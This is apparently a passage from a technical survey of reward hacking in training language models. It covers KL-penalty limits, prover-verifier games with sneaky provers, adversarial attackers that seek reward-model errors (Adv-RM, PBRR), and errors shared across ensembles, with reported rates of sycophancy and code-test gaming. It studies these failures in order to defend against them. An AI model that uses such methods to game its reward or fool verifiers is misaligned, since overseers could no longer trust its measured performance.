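If p is one in a million, the formula gives these limits:

| KL limit (nats) | Largest share of bad accepted outputs |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 13.8 | 100% |

The attacker needs 13.8 nats to produce only these outputs, but 5 nats are enough to produce them about 41% of the time. A rarity of one in a million under the reference policy therefore gives much less protection than it seems to.

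Scores without an upper limit can make the problem worse. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study reward errors with heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. They prove that some policies then reach an arbitrarily high learned reward at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose the reference policy produces an output over-scored by more than t with probability 1/t². If a new policy produces an output over-scored by more than a million once in 100,000 responses, its average learned reward rises by at least 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.00015 nats. If the errors have light tails, a KL limit does bound the average error, and the bound shrinks to zero with the limit. Capping the scores also rules out arbitrarily high rewards at near-zero divergence, though the figures in the table still apply.

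Developers use a KL penalty more often than a fixed limit. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on long reasoning tasks, analyses the case where the reference policy earns any reward with probability p. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max and the penalty has weight β, the probability that the best policy under the penalty gives to any set of outputs differs from the reference policy's by at most (e^(R_max/β) − 1) · p. Suppose only bad outputs earn a reward, as could happen on a problem too hard for the model. With p at one in a million and R_max = 1, a β of 0.1 allows bad outputs about 2% of the time. Halving β to 0.05 raises their share to 99.8%, so a modest change in β can remove the protection.

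The outcome is better on problems that the reference policy often solves. The penalized optimum multiplies the probability of every accepted output by the same factor, so the ratio of bad to good among them stays the same. If half of the reference policy's outputs are correct and accepted, about one in 500,000 accepted outputs remains bad. This holds only for the exact optimum, and an attacker would look for a different policy with the same acceptance rate, which could produce far more bad outputs.

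KL limits also exclude good policies, which is why Xu and colleagues regard KL penalties as overly pessimistic. The bound compares the trained policy with the best policy in Π, so shrinking Π can lower ε just by removing the best policies from the comparison. Yet KL limits are not always pessimistic enough to prevent hacking. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that a single sample of a poor response can lead many training methods to a very bad policy, even when the preference data covers good responses well and the policy stays close to the initial model.

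The reference policy itself may be less safe than the people whose behaviour it learned. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies reference policies that imitate trusted people. Suppose these people never take a certain action, but the imitator cannot rule it out and gives it a probability of 1%. The imitator is still a good model of them, because the KL divergence of their behaviour from its predictions is only 0.01 nats. Yet a policy that always takes the action has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the imitator. A policy with a finite KL divergence from the imitator could never take an action that the imitator gave exactly zero probability, but an imitator that has to account for uncertainty gives few actions zero probability.

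This doubt is greatest in situations unlike any the imitator has seen, so it also affects the premise about deployment prompts. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis and gives shorter ones more weight. One short hypothesis is that people behave as observed until some new event and then maximize the learned reward. No past data contradicts this, so the imitator must give it some weight, and a policy can exploit that weight with limited KL divergence from the imitator. The divergence depends mainly on how briefly one can describe the event and the reward. More training data makes simple new events rarer, but extremely slowly.

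Language models are not ideal Bayesian imitators, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. In an experiment with the language model Mixtral-8x7B as the reference policy, the trained agent did exploit the model's reluctance to rule out simple behaviours. The researchers describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. They propose a reference policy that asks for help when uncertain, but they do not yet have a practical way to test it.

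### What attacks can prove

The 2ε guarantee needs an upper bound on the error, but a successful attack proves only a lower bound. If testers find a policy in Π with a gap of 0.3, then ε is at least 0.3, apart from errors in sampling and labelling. A failed attack doesn't provide the upper bound either, because a better search might have succeeded.

Testing can put a statistical upper bound on how often a single attacker fools the auditor. Suppose testers draw 3,000 independent outputs from an attack policy and none of them fools the auditor. If the auditor's true failure rate were 0.1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time. The testers can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1% for this attacker on prompts like those in the test. The test doesn't show how often a different attacker would succeed.

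Even a modest change of policy can overturn such a result. Suppose the 3,000 outputs came from the reference policy, and its true failure rate is just under 0.1%. If failures are equally common on every prompt, a policy 5 nats away can fail about 80% of the time. For every policy within 5 nats to fail less than 1% of the time, the reference policy's failure rate would have to be about 10^−220, which is too low to establish with any feasible number of samples.

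Testers therefore search for failures instead of waiting for them to appear. Kwa and colleagues first scored sampled text with two reward models. The rewards that the 7-billion-parameter model Starling gave to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. Because sampling explores extreme scores inefficiently, they also used the model's gradients to search for texts with high rewards. The best text scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that producing it just 1% of the time would take 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This is some evidence against attacks on this reward model that gain much reward for few nats, but it is not a bound, especially since the search ignored how probable the text was.

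Failed attacks are more useful for comparing auditors. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* ranks verifiers by how they perform against several kinds of attack, and later verifiers were harder to fool. The researchers used a limited set of attacks that stayed relatively close to honest solutions. They say the results come closer to measuring soundness as the attacks become more comprehensive, and acknowledge that perfect soundness is impractical for neural networks.

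A true upper bound requires checking every relevant output or proving something about all of them. Checking is quick in the three-output example but impossible for a language model's responses to even one prompt. A guarantee for a language model therefore has to come from a proof, and the proof's assumptions must be checked too.

### An equilibrium theorem for verifiers

Kim and Lee prove such a result for their decoupled prover-verifier game. In this game, a faithful translator rewrites a fixed solver's solutions, and a sneaky translator, which also sees the correct answer, argues for a wrong one. The verifier scores each proof between 0 and 1 and is penalized whenever the score differs from the truth, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each translator gets a larger reward for a higher score, but always gets less if it abandons its role, for example if the faithful translator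 changes the solver's answer.

The verifier commits first, and the translators respond. By the theorem, the three players are at equilibrium exactly when the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is both complete and sound. Here, a complete verifier gives a score of 1 to every correct proof that the faithful translator produces, but not necessarily to other correct proofs, and a sound verifier gives a score of 0 to every proof of a wrong answer.

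The proof assumes that the verifier could be a perfect classifier, with zero loss against any translators. Since it moves first, it must also have zero loss at equilibrium. If some proof of a wrong answer scored above 0, the sneaky translator would gain by switching to it on that problem, and the verifier would then have a positive loss, which contradicts the equilibrium. Rejecting a correct proof from the faithful translator would also cause a loss.

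Together, the theorem and the one-sided bound guarantee that a policy that maximizes the verifier's score is correct at least as often as the solver, because a sound verifier never over-scores and the faithful translator gets full credit whenever the solver is right. Kim and Lee's solver answered 57% of the test problems correctly, so at equilibrium the policy would be guaranteed to answer at least 57% of those problems correctly.

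The proof depends most on the assumption of a perfect classifier, which the three-output example violates. It also assumes that a translator can change its output on one problem without affecting its outputs on others, while a change to a neural network's weights usually affects many outputs. The game requires the correct answer to every problem it uses. An earlier version of the theorem, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, also requires every problem to have a positive probability and at least one correct and one incorrect solution. The guarantee therefore does not cover problems outside the game's distribution. That paper acknowledges that language models do not match its assumptions exactly, because they give random outputs and cannot represent every possible strategy.

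Requiring zero error is another limitation. Hammond and Adam-Day allow a verifier to make errors, provided that the probability of error stays small on every problem and against every prover. They show that when such errors are allowed in the single-message game that Anil and colleagues studied, and the game's restrictions on strategies are relaxed, a pair of players can be at equilibrium without being reliable, or reliable without being at equilibrium.

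Averaging alone can cause such a mismatch. Suppose provers can fool one verifier 5% of the time on every problem, and can fool another every time on 2% of the problems but never on the rest. The second verifier has the lower average error, so minimizing average error would select it, even though it offers no protection on those 2%. Hammond and Adam-Day avoid this mismatch by having the players optimize the worst error over all problems. The guarantee then tolerates small errors, but training has to minimize a worst case that no finite sample reveals directly.

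In their experiment, GPT-4o acted as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The verifier judged whether Python programs met their specifications, and half of the programs contained a subtle bug. Training with the new protocols raised its accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. To approximate the worst case, the researchers repeated each test ten times and counted the programs that the verifier misjudged every time. Most protocols reduced this number, but the test used the provers from training, so it did not cover every possible prover. Hammond and Adam-Day caution that the method does not guarantee safety in its current form.

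Kim and Lee's training run also made progress toward soundness without reaching it. The sneaky translator needed more training steps to find convincing wrong proofs in the second round than in the first, but it still found them.

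## Finding the policy that exposes the reward's largest errors

The 2ε guarantee requires an attacker that finds the largest gap in Π. Dann and colleagues propose searching for this gap with reinforcement learning, rewarding the attacker for reaching places where the audited model is wrong. They first developed the method for learned simulators, which predict how an environment responds to an agent's actions, then extended it to reward models. The extension is exact in one case where their theorem for simulators gives only an upper bound. However, their proposed procedure for collecting human feedback does not search for the largest error.

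### From single-step errors to a bound for every policy

A simulator takes a state s, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, and an action a, and predicts the next state. Developers usually fit it by minimizing the average prediction error on recorded data, and then train a policy inside it. The policy can learn to seek out the few transitions that the simulator gets wrong. Dann and colleagues therefore choose the simulator M̂ by solving

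min over M̂ of max over π of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|

where M is the real environment. V_π is now the total reward that π collects over time, with each further step discounted by a factor γ.

Solving this directly would require a search over all policies at every update of the simulator. The paper instead bounds the gap using errors on single steps. Let d_π(s, a) be the average discounted number of times that π takes action a in state s, and let d_data(s, a) be the share of the collected data with that state and action. The coverage constant κ is the smallest number for which

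d_π(s, a) ≤ κ · d_data(s, a)

for every policy in Π and every state and action. The total error that any policy meets is then at most κ times the average error on the data, so one measurement on the data gives a bound for all policies at once.

For a reward model, the state can be a prompt and the action a whole response. The largest gap is then at most κ times the average absolute scoring error on the data. Suppose one response makes up 0.1% of the data for a prompt but 20% of an attack policy's outputs. Then κ is at least 200, so the bound allows a gap of 0.2 even if the average error on the data is only 0.001.

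If Π contains every policy, κ is at least the number of possible responses, because at least one response has no more than an equal share of the data and some policy always gives that response. With the 10^4,699 responses of 1,000 tokens in the earlier example, the bound is useless. A KL limit does not solve this problem, because a policy within 5 nats of the reference policy can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million output to 41%. If the data comes from the reference policy, this requires a κ of about 410,000, even though a κ of 148 (about e^5) is enough to guarantee that every policy stays within 5 nats.

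Dann and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold if the data misses the states an adversary will visit. They propose collecting data where the simulator is currently wrong, which requires an attacker that can find those places.

### The Error-MDP

A Markov decision process (MDP), the standard description of a reinforcement learning problem, consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and rewards. The Error-MDP has the same states, actions and transitions as the real environment, but its reward is the simulator's error at each step. This error is the Wasserstein distance between the real and predicted distributions of the next state, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If both distributions put all their probability on a single state, the error is the distance between those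 two states.

The derivation starts from an exact formula. A policy's value gap is γ times the discounted sum, along its real trajectories, of the simulator's errors in predicting the value of the next state. Each of these errors is at most L_v times the Wasserstein distance, where L_v limits how fast the predicted value can change between nearby states. Adding them up gives:

max over π of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)| ≤ γ · L_v · (highest return in the Error-MDP)

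If even the best error-seeking policy collects little error, no policy in Π can have a large gap. The converse is false, because a policy can collect large errors that cancel or have no effect on its reward. In one of the paper's examples, a television shows static in the background. A simulator that omits the static gives the right value for every policy, but an attacker could earn reward in the Error-MDP by watching the screen. The theorem is therefore only an upper bound, although the paper presents the result as a duality and error-seeking as the optimal attack.

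For reward models, the one-sided game avoids this looseness. Suppose the dynamics are known and only the reward is wrong. A policy then visits the same states whichever reward scores it, so

V_π(R̂) − V_π(R) = sum over (s, a) of d_π(s, a) · [R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)]

The right side is the return of π in an MDP whose reward is R̂ − R, so the attacker's best response is the optimal policy for that reward. Text generation fits this case well because the next state is the text so far plus the chosen token. For the two-sided gap, the attacker can solve the MDP twice, once with R̂ − R and once with R − R̂, and keep the policy with the larger gap.

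Dann and colleagues instead use the absolute error |R − R̂|, which again gives only an upper bound. Over-scoring and under-scoring both count in the attacker's favor, even though errors of opposite sign cancel in the gap.

### The saddle-point theorem

The full method alternates between the two players. The attack policy collects real transitions, and a critic network learns to tell them from simulated ones. The simulator then updates to reduce the difference, while the attack policy updates to find states where the difference is large. Limiting how steeply the critic's output can change makes its score an estimate of the Wasserstein distance.

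Dann and colleagues prove that a related game converges to a saddle point. Its payoff is

L(M̂, d) = (average Wasserstein error under d) − λ · KL(d ‖ u)

where d is a distribution over states and actions, u is a fixed starting distribution and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The simulator minimizes L, and its opponent chooses d to maximize it. A player's regret here means how much worse it did over T rounds than the best single choice in hindsight. The duality gap of the two players' average strategies is at most the sum of their regrets divided by T. If each has a regret of 100 after 10,000 rounds, the gap is at most 0.02.

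In this game, unlike in the original, the opponent may choose any distribution over states and actions, including one that no policy could produce, and it gains from prediction errors whether or not they affect the reward. The theorem assumes that both regrets grow more slowly than T, which the paper does not prove for neural networks or for its own rule of sampling in proportion to the estimated error. It also does not prove that this sampling lowers κ. A separate guarantee for a finite number of rounds assumes that every round's data covers Π with the same κ.

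### Experiments on control tasks

In the simplest experiment, an agent moves in a square divided by a wall with a narrow gap, where a strong wind pushes the agent downward. Random data rarely covers the gap, so the first simulator fails to predict the wind. The critic finds this error, later rounds sample data from the gap, and the final simulator predicts the wind correctly.

The researchers then tested five control tasks with between 3 and 23 state dimensions. The initial data under-represented sensitive regions, such as ground contact and joint limits, where small differences in state have large effects. The table gives the root-mean-square prediction error for a standard simulator and for the adversarial method:

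| Task | Sensitive regions: standard → adversarial | Reduction | All regions: standard → adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.178 → 0.081 | 2.20 times | 0.055 → 0.076 |
| Reacher | 0.154 → 0.100 | 1.55 times | 0.108 → 0.080 |
| Hopper | 0.140 → 0.075 | 1.86 times | 0.100 → 0.068 |
| Swimmer | 0.383 → 0.205 | 1.86 times | 0.282 → 0.184 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.235 → 0.135 | 1.74 times | 0.232 → 0.134 |

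On Pendulum, the average error rose by 38%, which the paper attributes to the simulator using its limited capacity for the sensitive regions. The comparison gives the adversarial method an advantage, because the standard simulator saw only the initial biased data. Some of the improvement may come from having any new data from the neglected regions. A baseline that collected the same amount of new data at random would have separated this effect from the effect of choosing the data adversarially.

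In a further experiment on four tasks, both methods had a million steps in the real environment, which was a physics program. The baseline collected data with a policy that pursued only the task reward. The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside each finished simulator and tested them in the real environment. Policies trained with the adversarial method's simulators came close to the best possible return on all four tasks, while those trained with the baseline's could balance a pole on a cart but failed at swinging the pole up and at the pendulum and reacher tasks.

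This is good evidence for adversarial data collection, but it does not test the pure game. The attack policy received an equal mix of task reward and critic score, because a policy trained only on the critic score might spend its time on irrelevant dynamics, such as the motion of a robot that has fallen over. The final simulator was also a separate model, fitted to the collected data in the standard way.

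The error also depends on how strong the attacker is. On Hopper, limiting the extra weight on adversarial samples to a factor of 3 gave an error of 0.077 in the sensitive regions. Raising the limit to 10 increased the error to 0.119, and the results varied more between runs. The paper has no experiments with language models or reward models trained on human preferences, and lists language models as future work.

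### The loop with human labels

For reward models, Dann and colleagues propose this loop:

1. Fit the reward model to all the human labels so far.
2. Train a policy to maximize its score.
3. Show the policy's outputs to people, who correct them, for example by saying that another output is better.
4. Add these labels to the data and repeat.

They call the minimax objective "arguably the formal objective function" of this process. However, the policy in step 2 maximizes R̂, while the attacker in the one-sided game maximizes R̂ − R. The two can choose different outputs:

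| Output | True reward | Learned reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 too high |
| F | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 too low |

The policy that maximizes the learned reward always gives D. People confirm its score, the reward model doesn't change, and the loop stops without anyone seeing E or F. The final policy loses 0.4 compared with always giving F. A KL penalty would help by keeping some randomness in the policy. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives all three outputs equally often, the trained policy gives E 26% of the time and F 3.5%, so people would eventually label both. With a real language model, however, a good output that scores too low may be far too rare for this to work.

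The one-sided bound splits the regret into the over-scoring of the trained policy and the under-scoring of the best one. Once people have corrected the scores of everything the trained policy produces, only the second part remains. If the reward never scores anything too low, that part cannot be positive, so the loop can stop only at a best policy. The highest-scoring policy is therefore the right one to check when all errors are over-scoring, even if another policy has a larger error. The pessimistic auditors described earlier lower scores instead, because they have a fixed dataset and cannot ask for another label after the policy finds an over-scored output.

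An attacker that maximized R̂ − R directly would need to know R for outputs that nobody has labelled. In the simulator game, the critic's false alarms get corrected because they lead to real data being collected where the critic was wrong. With a reward model, each check requires a human judgement, and a comparison provides less information than a measurement. Dann and colleagues give no way to estimate the error before people label the outputs.

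### Repairing a hand-written reward

*Repairing Reward Functions with Human Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) tested a similar loop. Its method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), mentioned earlier, corrects a hand-written reward on the assumption that the reward's errors are over-scoring. The paper defends this assumption by arguing that most known examples of reward hacking involve rewards that are too generous. PBRR trains a neural network on comparisons to learn a correction term g, which it adds to the hand-written reward.

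Each round trains a policy on the corrected reward, samples k trajectories (complete runs of the task) from it and k from a reference policy, and asks for a preference on all k² pairs. The correction then minimizes a loss with three terms:

- the Bradley–Terry loss, which favours agreement with the preferences;
- a penalty on g² for both trajectories in every pair that the hand-written reward already ranks correctly;
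- a penalty on g² for the preferred trajectory in every pair that it ranks wrongly.

The network can fix a wrong ranking by raising the preferred trajectory's score or lowering the other's. The last term penalizes changes to the preferred trajectory's score, which makes the network lower the other's. The weights on both penalties shrink as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, so the method can still learn to raise scores if the assumption is wrong.

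The researchers used four tasks in which the hand-written reward leads to reward hacking:

| Task | Hand-written reward | Result of training on it | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic rules | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns even when infections are low | 6,241 |
| Insulin dosing | Favours low treatment costs | Poor patient health | 1,521 |
| Motorway traffic | Favours high average speed | Autonomous cars block the on-ramp | 361 |
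| Watering tomatoes | Also rewards a sprinkler that makes tomatoes look watered | The agent stays at the sprinkler | 361 |

A program generated all the preferences from the true reward, with random errors that follow the Bradley–Terry model. The results therefore don't show how well the method works with real people, who would find it hard to compare whole runs of hundreds of steps. The comparisons also overlap heavily, since the 6,241 in the pandemic task come from only 158 trajectories.

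After two rounds, PBRR had a higher true reward than every alternative on three tasks and matched the best alternative on traffic. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and correcting the hand-written reward with the standard loss. The researchers later added six random seeds to the original three. On every task except traffic, PBRR was significantly better than each alternative in at least one round, and no alternative was significantly better than PBRR once PBRR had collected preferences.

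The tomato task also shows why checking only the highest-scoring policy can fail. One alternative to PBRR compared that policy's trajectories only with each other. The policy went straight to the sprinkler and passed a few tomatoes on the way. Trajectories that watered more of these tomatoes won the comparisons, so the correction raised the reward along that route, and the agent never explored the rest of the grid. PBRR compares the sprinkler trajectories with those of a reference policy that waters three other tomatoes, which shows that the reward overrates the sprinkler. The three-term loss is also necessary, because with the standard loss, the reward for the reference policy's actions rose and the agent learned to copy them instead of looking for something better.

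The reference policy does not have to perform well. Replacing it with a randomly initialized network barely changed the results, apparently because it only has to behave differently from the trained policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it does at least as well as the reference, though this is a weak guarantee when the reference is random. The proof assumes that the preferences are error-free and cover every trajectory the two policies can produce, and that the corrected reward reproduces all of those preferences.

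PBRR can also stop too early. Suppose the reference output has a true and a learned reward of 1, a second output has a true reward of 2 but a learned reward of 5, and a third has a true reward of 3 but a learned reward of 4. The policy gives the second output, and people prefer it to the reference. The learned reward already ranks the pair that way, so error-free preferences give no reason to lower the 5, and the policy never tries the third output. Measuring the second output's true reward directly would fix this. Random errors in the preferences can also help. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would choose the reference over the second output 27% of the time, while the learned reward predicts 2%, and enough comparisons would expose the difference.

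The researchers describe a version that avoids such dead ends by comparing, among the policies that could still be optimal, the two whose difference in value is most uncertain. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, this version's total regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. They confirmed this growth on random problems with six states and 729 policies, but did not use this comparison on the four main tasks because finding such a pair is intractable for complex neural rewards.

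PBRR depends on the hand-written reward being informative. When it started from a random network instead of a hand-written reward, it did not reach near-optimal performance on the tomato task. It did repair, in a single round, a traffic reward that scored good driving too low because it left out the benefit of speed. New policies trained for longer on the repaired rewards did as well or better on the traffic and pandemic tasks, but eventually got worse on insulin dosing. The loop had checked only policies with a fixed amount of training, and longer training can reach errors that none of those policies exposed.

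## Using a second reward model to decide which outputs are bad

An attacker needs to estimate the true reward of unlabelled outputs. Adv-RM, which Bukharin and colleagues introduced in April 2025, does this with a second reward model. If the model under attack scores an output highly and the second model scores it very low, Adv-RM treats the output as bad. The method needs no human labels beyond the original preference data, but it can find only errors that the two models do not share.

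### Building the training pairs

Adv-RM first rescales both models' scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Write R̂₁ for the target, the model under attack, and R̂₂ for the second model. The attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning on this reward:

- R̂₁(x, y) − λ · R̂₂(x, y), if R̂₁(x, y) > T(x)
- R̂₁(x, y) − C, otherwise

The threshold T(x) is the target's average score for the reference policy's responses to the prompt. The constant C ensures that an output below the threshold always gets a lower reward than one above it. The attacker therefore learns to beat the average response first and then to lower the second model's score.

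The researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ. Such a large weight is useful because two models can give a good answer different scores. Suppose the target scores one output 3 and the second model scores it 1, while another output gets 1 and −1. The models disagree by 2 in both cases, but the first output is probably good, since both its scores are above average. With λ = 10, the attacker's reward is 3 − 10 = −7 for the first output and 1 + 10 = 11 for the second.

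Adv-RM collects the outputs that the attacker produces during training and keeps those that pass two tests. The target's score must exceed T(x), and the weighted difference R̂₁ − λR̂₂ must be more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for the reference policy's responses (a z-score above 1.96). If the differences for the reference policy's responses are normally distributed, about 2.5% of those responses would pass the second test.

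Each remaining attack becomes the rejected response in a training pair. The preferred response comes from the reference policy and must score above average on the target. The researchers add about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch with the Bradley–Terry loss. In the next round, they attack this new model and add the resulting pairs to the earlier ones. They stop after two rounds, when the attack no longer succeeds.

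### How often the attacks succeed

Bukharin and colleagues first tested the attack in a synthetic setting like that of Gao and colleagues, with Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold reward model. They trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on comparisons that the gold model had labelled. The two models differed only in the order of their training data.

An attack met the standard criterion if the target preferred it to a comparison response while the 70-billion-parameter model preferred the comparison response. The strict criterion required an above-average score from the target and a score at least 1.96 standard deviations below average from the larger model. The success rates on 128 test prompts were:

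| Attack | Standard | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing words with synonyms | 18.8% | 0% |
| Rewriting in another style | 0% | 0% |
| Using an answer to a different prompt | 0% | 0% |
| Training a policy on the target's score for too long | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Adv-RM | 100% | 100% |

The first two baselines were designed to fool text classifiers, so their failure is not surprising. The over-trained policy is a more informative comparison, because people would check the outputs of a similar policy in the human-feedback loop that Dann and colleagues propose. It often wrote good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting. The attacker found far more failures when it was rewarded for an estimated error than when it was rewarded for a high score.

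The details of the attack reward also matter. The strict success rate on the training prompts was 93%, but it fell to 73% without the filter, 16% with equal weights on the two models, and 0% without the threshold.

The researchers then attacked three reward models that were among the best on RewardBench, a standard test, at the time. Each attacker started from an 8-billion-parameter language model. Human annotators and two language models judged whether the attack was really worse than the comparison response:

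| Target | Second model | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | An in-house model | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The paper's summary reports success rates of over 80%. By human judgement, the rate is over 80% for two of the three models and slightly below 80% for the third. The human figures come from four annotators and 50 samples per method, so the two lower rates have standard errors of 5 to 6 percentage points. The same annotators judged that synonym replacement and over-training succeeded 13% to 24% of the time. Llama 405B's low figure of 24% may mean that the attacks fooled this judge too, as the researchers suggest.

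The bad answers differed between target models. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model did not penalize nonsense in the middle of a long text, and the 340-billion-parameter one rewarded responses without punctuation. Attacks transferred weakly between the Skywork model and the others, and not at all between the two Nemotron models. One would expect this from an attacker that earns its reward from errors specific to one model.

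The human judgements also indicate how reliable the automatic labels are. When people did not confirm an attack, they thought it was as good as the comparison response or better. If the lowest confirmation rate, 79%, also held for the training pairs, the reward model would be trained on a preference that people do not share in about 210 of every 1,000 pairs.

### Disagreement as a sign of poor quality

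In the synthetic setting, Bukharin and colleagues also measured the correlation between the two small models' disagreement and the larger model's score. It was −0.05 for ordinary responses from the reference policy, so disagreement explained about 0.3% of the variation in the score. For the attacker's outputs it was −0.70, so disagreement explained about half.

They conclude that disagreement is useful for finding very bad outputs but not for ranking ordinary ones. Some ensemble methods subtract a penalty for disagreement from every reward during policy training. If the correlation is close to zero for most outputs, this penalty mainly adds noise. Adv-RM uses disagreement only in the extreme cases.

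The correlation of −0.70 calls for some caution. The attacker's outputs cover a wider range of disagreement than ordinary responses, which tends to strengthen a correlation. The paper also uses the same symbol for plain disagreement and for the weighted difference R̂₁ − λR̂₂, so it is unclear which one was measured. If it was the weighted difference, the result mostly shows that the second model is good at recognizing these attacks, because its score dominates the difference when λ is around 10.

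### Effects on policy training

Bukharin and colleagues tested whether the repaired reward resists hacking by training 8-billion-parameter reward models on human preferences and then optimizing policies of the same size against them. Policies optimized against the Adv-RM reward stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as those optimized against a conventional reward. Accuracy on RewardBench changed little, from 83.3% to 84.0%, so the additional pairs did not harm the scoring of ordinary responses.

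In the synthetic setting, where the researchers could track the gold score, Adv-RM only slightly raised the best score that a policy reached and mostly prevented the later decline. A developer who can tell when a conventional run peaks could stop it there and get most of the same quality. Adv-RM is more valuable when nobody can tell, which is common because human evaluation is slow. Two rounds of Adv-RM took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for the conventional procedure.

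About 1,000 adversarial pairs gave the best policies, and adding more made the policies worse. The researchers suspect that the attacks are too similar to each other, so the reward model overfits to them. The strongest competing method, RRM, adds comparisons with answers to other prompts. It needs no attacker, but policy training was less stable with it than with Adv-RM.

### Errors that both models share

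Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM may miss a bad response if every reward model scores it highly. A decomposition from Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, shows why. They write each model's score as the true reward plus a shared error c and an error u specific to that model:

R̂₁ = R + c + u₁ and R̂₂ = R + c + u₂

Substituting these into Adv-RM's attack reward gives

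R̂₁ − λR̂₂ = (1 − λ)(R + c) + u₁ − λu₂

The true reward and the shared error enter the attacker's reward only as a sum, so the attacker's reward cannot distinguish them. Suppose a flattering but wrong answer has a true reward of −2, and both models score it 4 points too high. Both scores are then 2, and with λ = 10 the attacker's reward is 2 − 10 × 2 = −18. It gets the same reward for an excellent answer with a true reward of 2 that both models score correctly. Training therefore discourages the attacker from producing outputs that both models overrate.

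The formula also shows how a good output can get a bad label. The plain difference R̂₁ − R̂₂ equals u₁ − u₂, which is large if the target overrates the output or if the second model underrates it. Because λ exceeds 1, the attacker gains more when the second model underrates an output than when the target overrates it by the same amount.

Adding more reward models does not reveal a shared error. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding any function to the true reward and subtracting the same function from the shared error. Every model's scores stay the same, so no calculation on those scores can tell the two cases apart. They also show what happens to the average of J models if the errors c and u are independent:

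- The variance of the average score's error is Var(c) + Var(u)/J.
- The average squared disagreement is Var(u) · (J − 1)/J.

For two models with Var(c) = 4 and Var(u) = 0.1, the error variance is 4.05 and the disagreement is 0.05. Swapping the two variances lowers the error variance to 2.1 and raises the disagreement to 2, so the pair that agrees more closely is less accurate.

Detecting the shared part therefore requires outside labels, as auditing a single verifier does. Another learned model is a poor replacement for them. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as estimates of true quality, and their rankings correlated at 0.42 on grade-school mathematics but at −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Collecting enough reliable outside labels can also be expensive. The researchers estimated that a useful bound on the error for the mathematics problems would require about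 100,000 pairs of responses, but they had only 80, which gave an uninformative bound.

### How common shared errors are

To study shared errors, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each five times as a reward model. When one reward model picked the best of several responses, others fine-tuned from the same pretrained model also overrated its choice, while those from different pretrained models scored it significantly lower. This suggests that the two models in Adv-RM's synthetic test, which differed only in data order, shared many errors. The attacker still succeeded on every test prompt by finding errors they did not share.

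Different pretraining did not remove all the shared errors. With an ensemble of five such models as the reward, the share of assistant responses written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50%. Summaries doubled in length, and the passages they copied from the source also doubled. Training for factual accuracy produced short summaries with fewer numbers. Every model in the ensemble rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that disagreement among the models is a good guide to uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad training examples, but policy training can move outputs far from the data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

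More recent reward models also share some errors and differ in others. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the leader on RewardBench 2. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it came with an expression of doubt. But an older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalized them, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for the original bias. Adv-RM could expose length bias by using an old and a new model together, but the shared preference for confident answers would be much harder to find.

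A policy can find shared errors even when the attacker avoids them. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on grade-school mathematics with several language models as evaluators. Accuracy rose at first, but in longer training it fell while the combined reward kept rising, because the model had found strategies that worked on all the evaluators.

Beigi and colleagues tested Adv-RM itself on three kinds of reward hacking. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B, including an ordinary ensemble that averages several reward models:

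| Reward used in training | Sycophancy | Length in tokens | Gaming of code tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Single reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Averaged ensemble | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |

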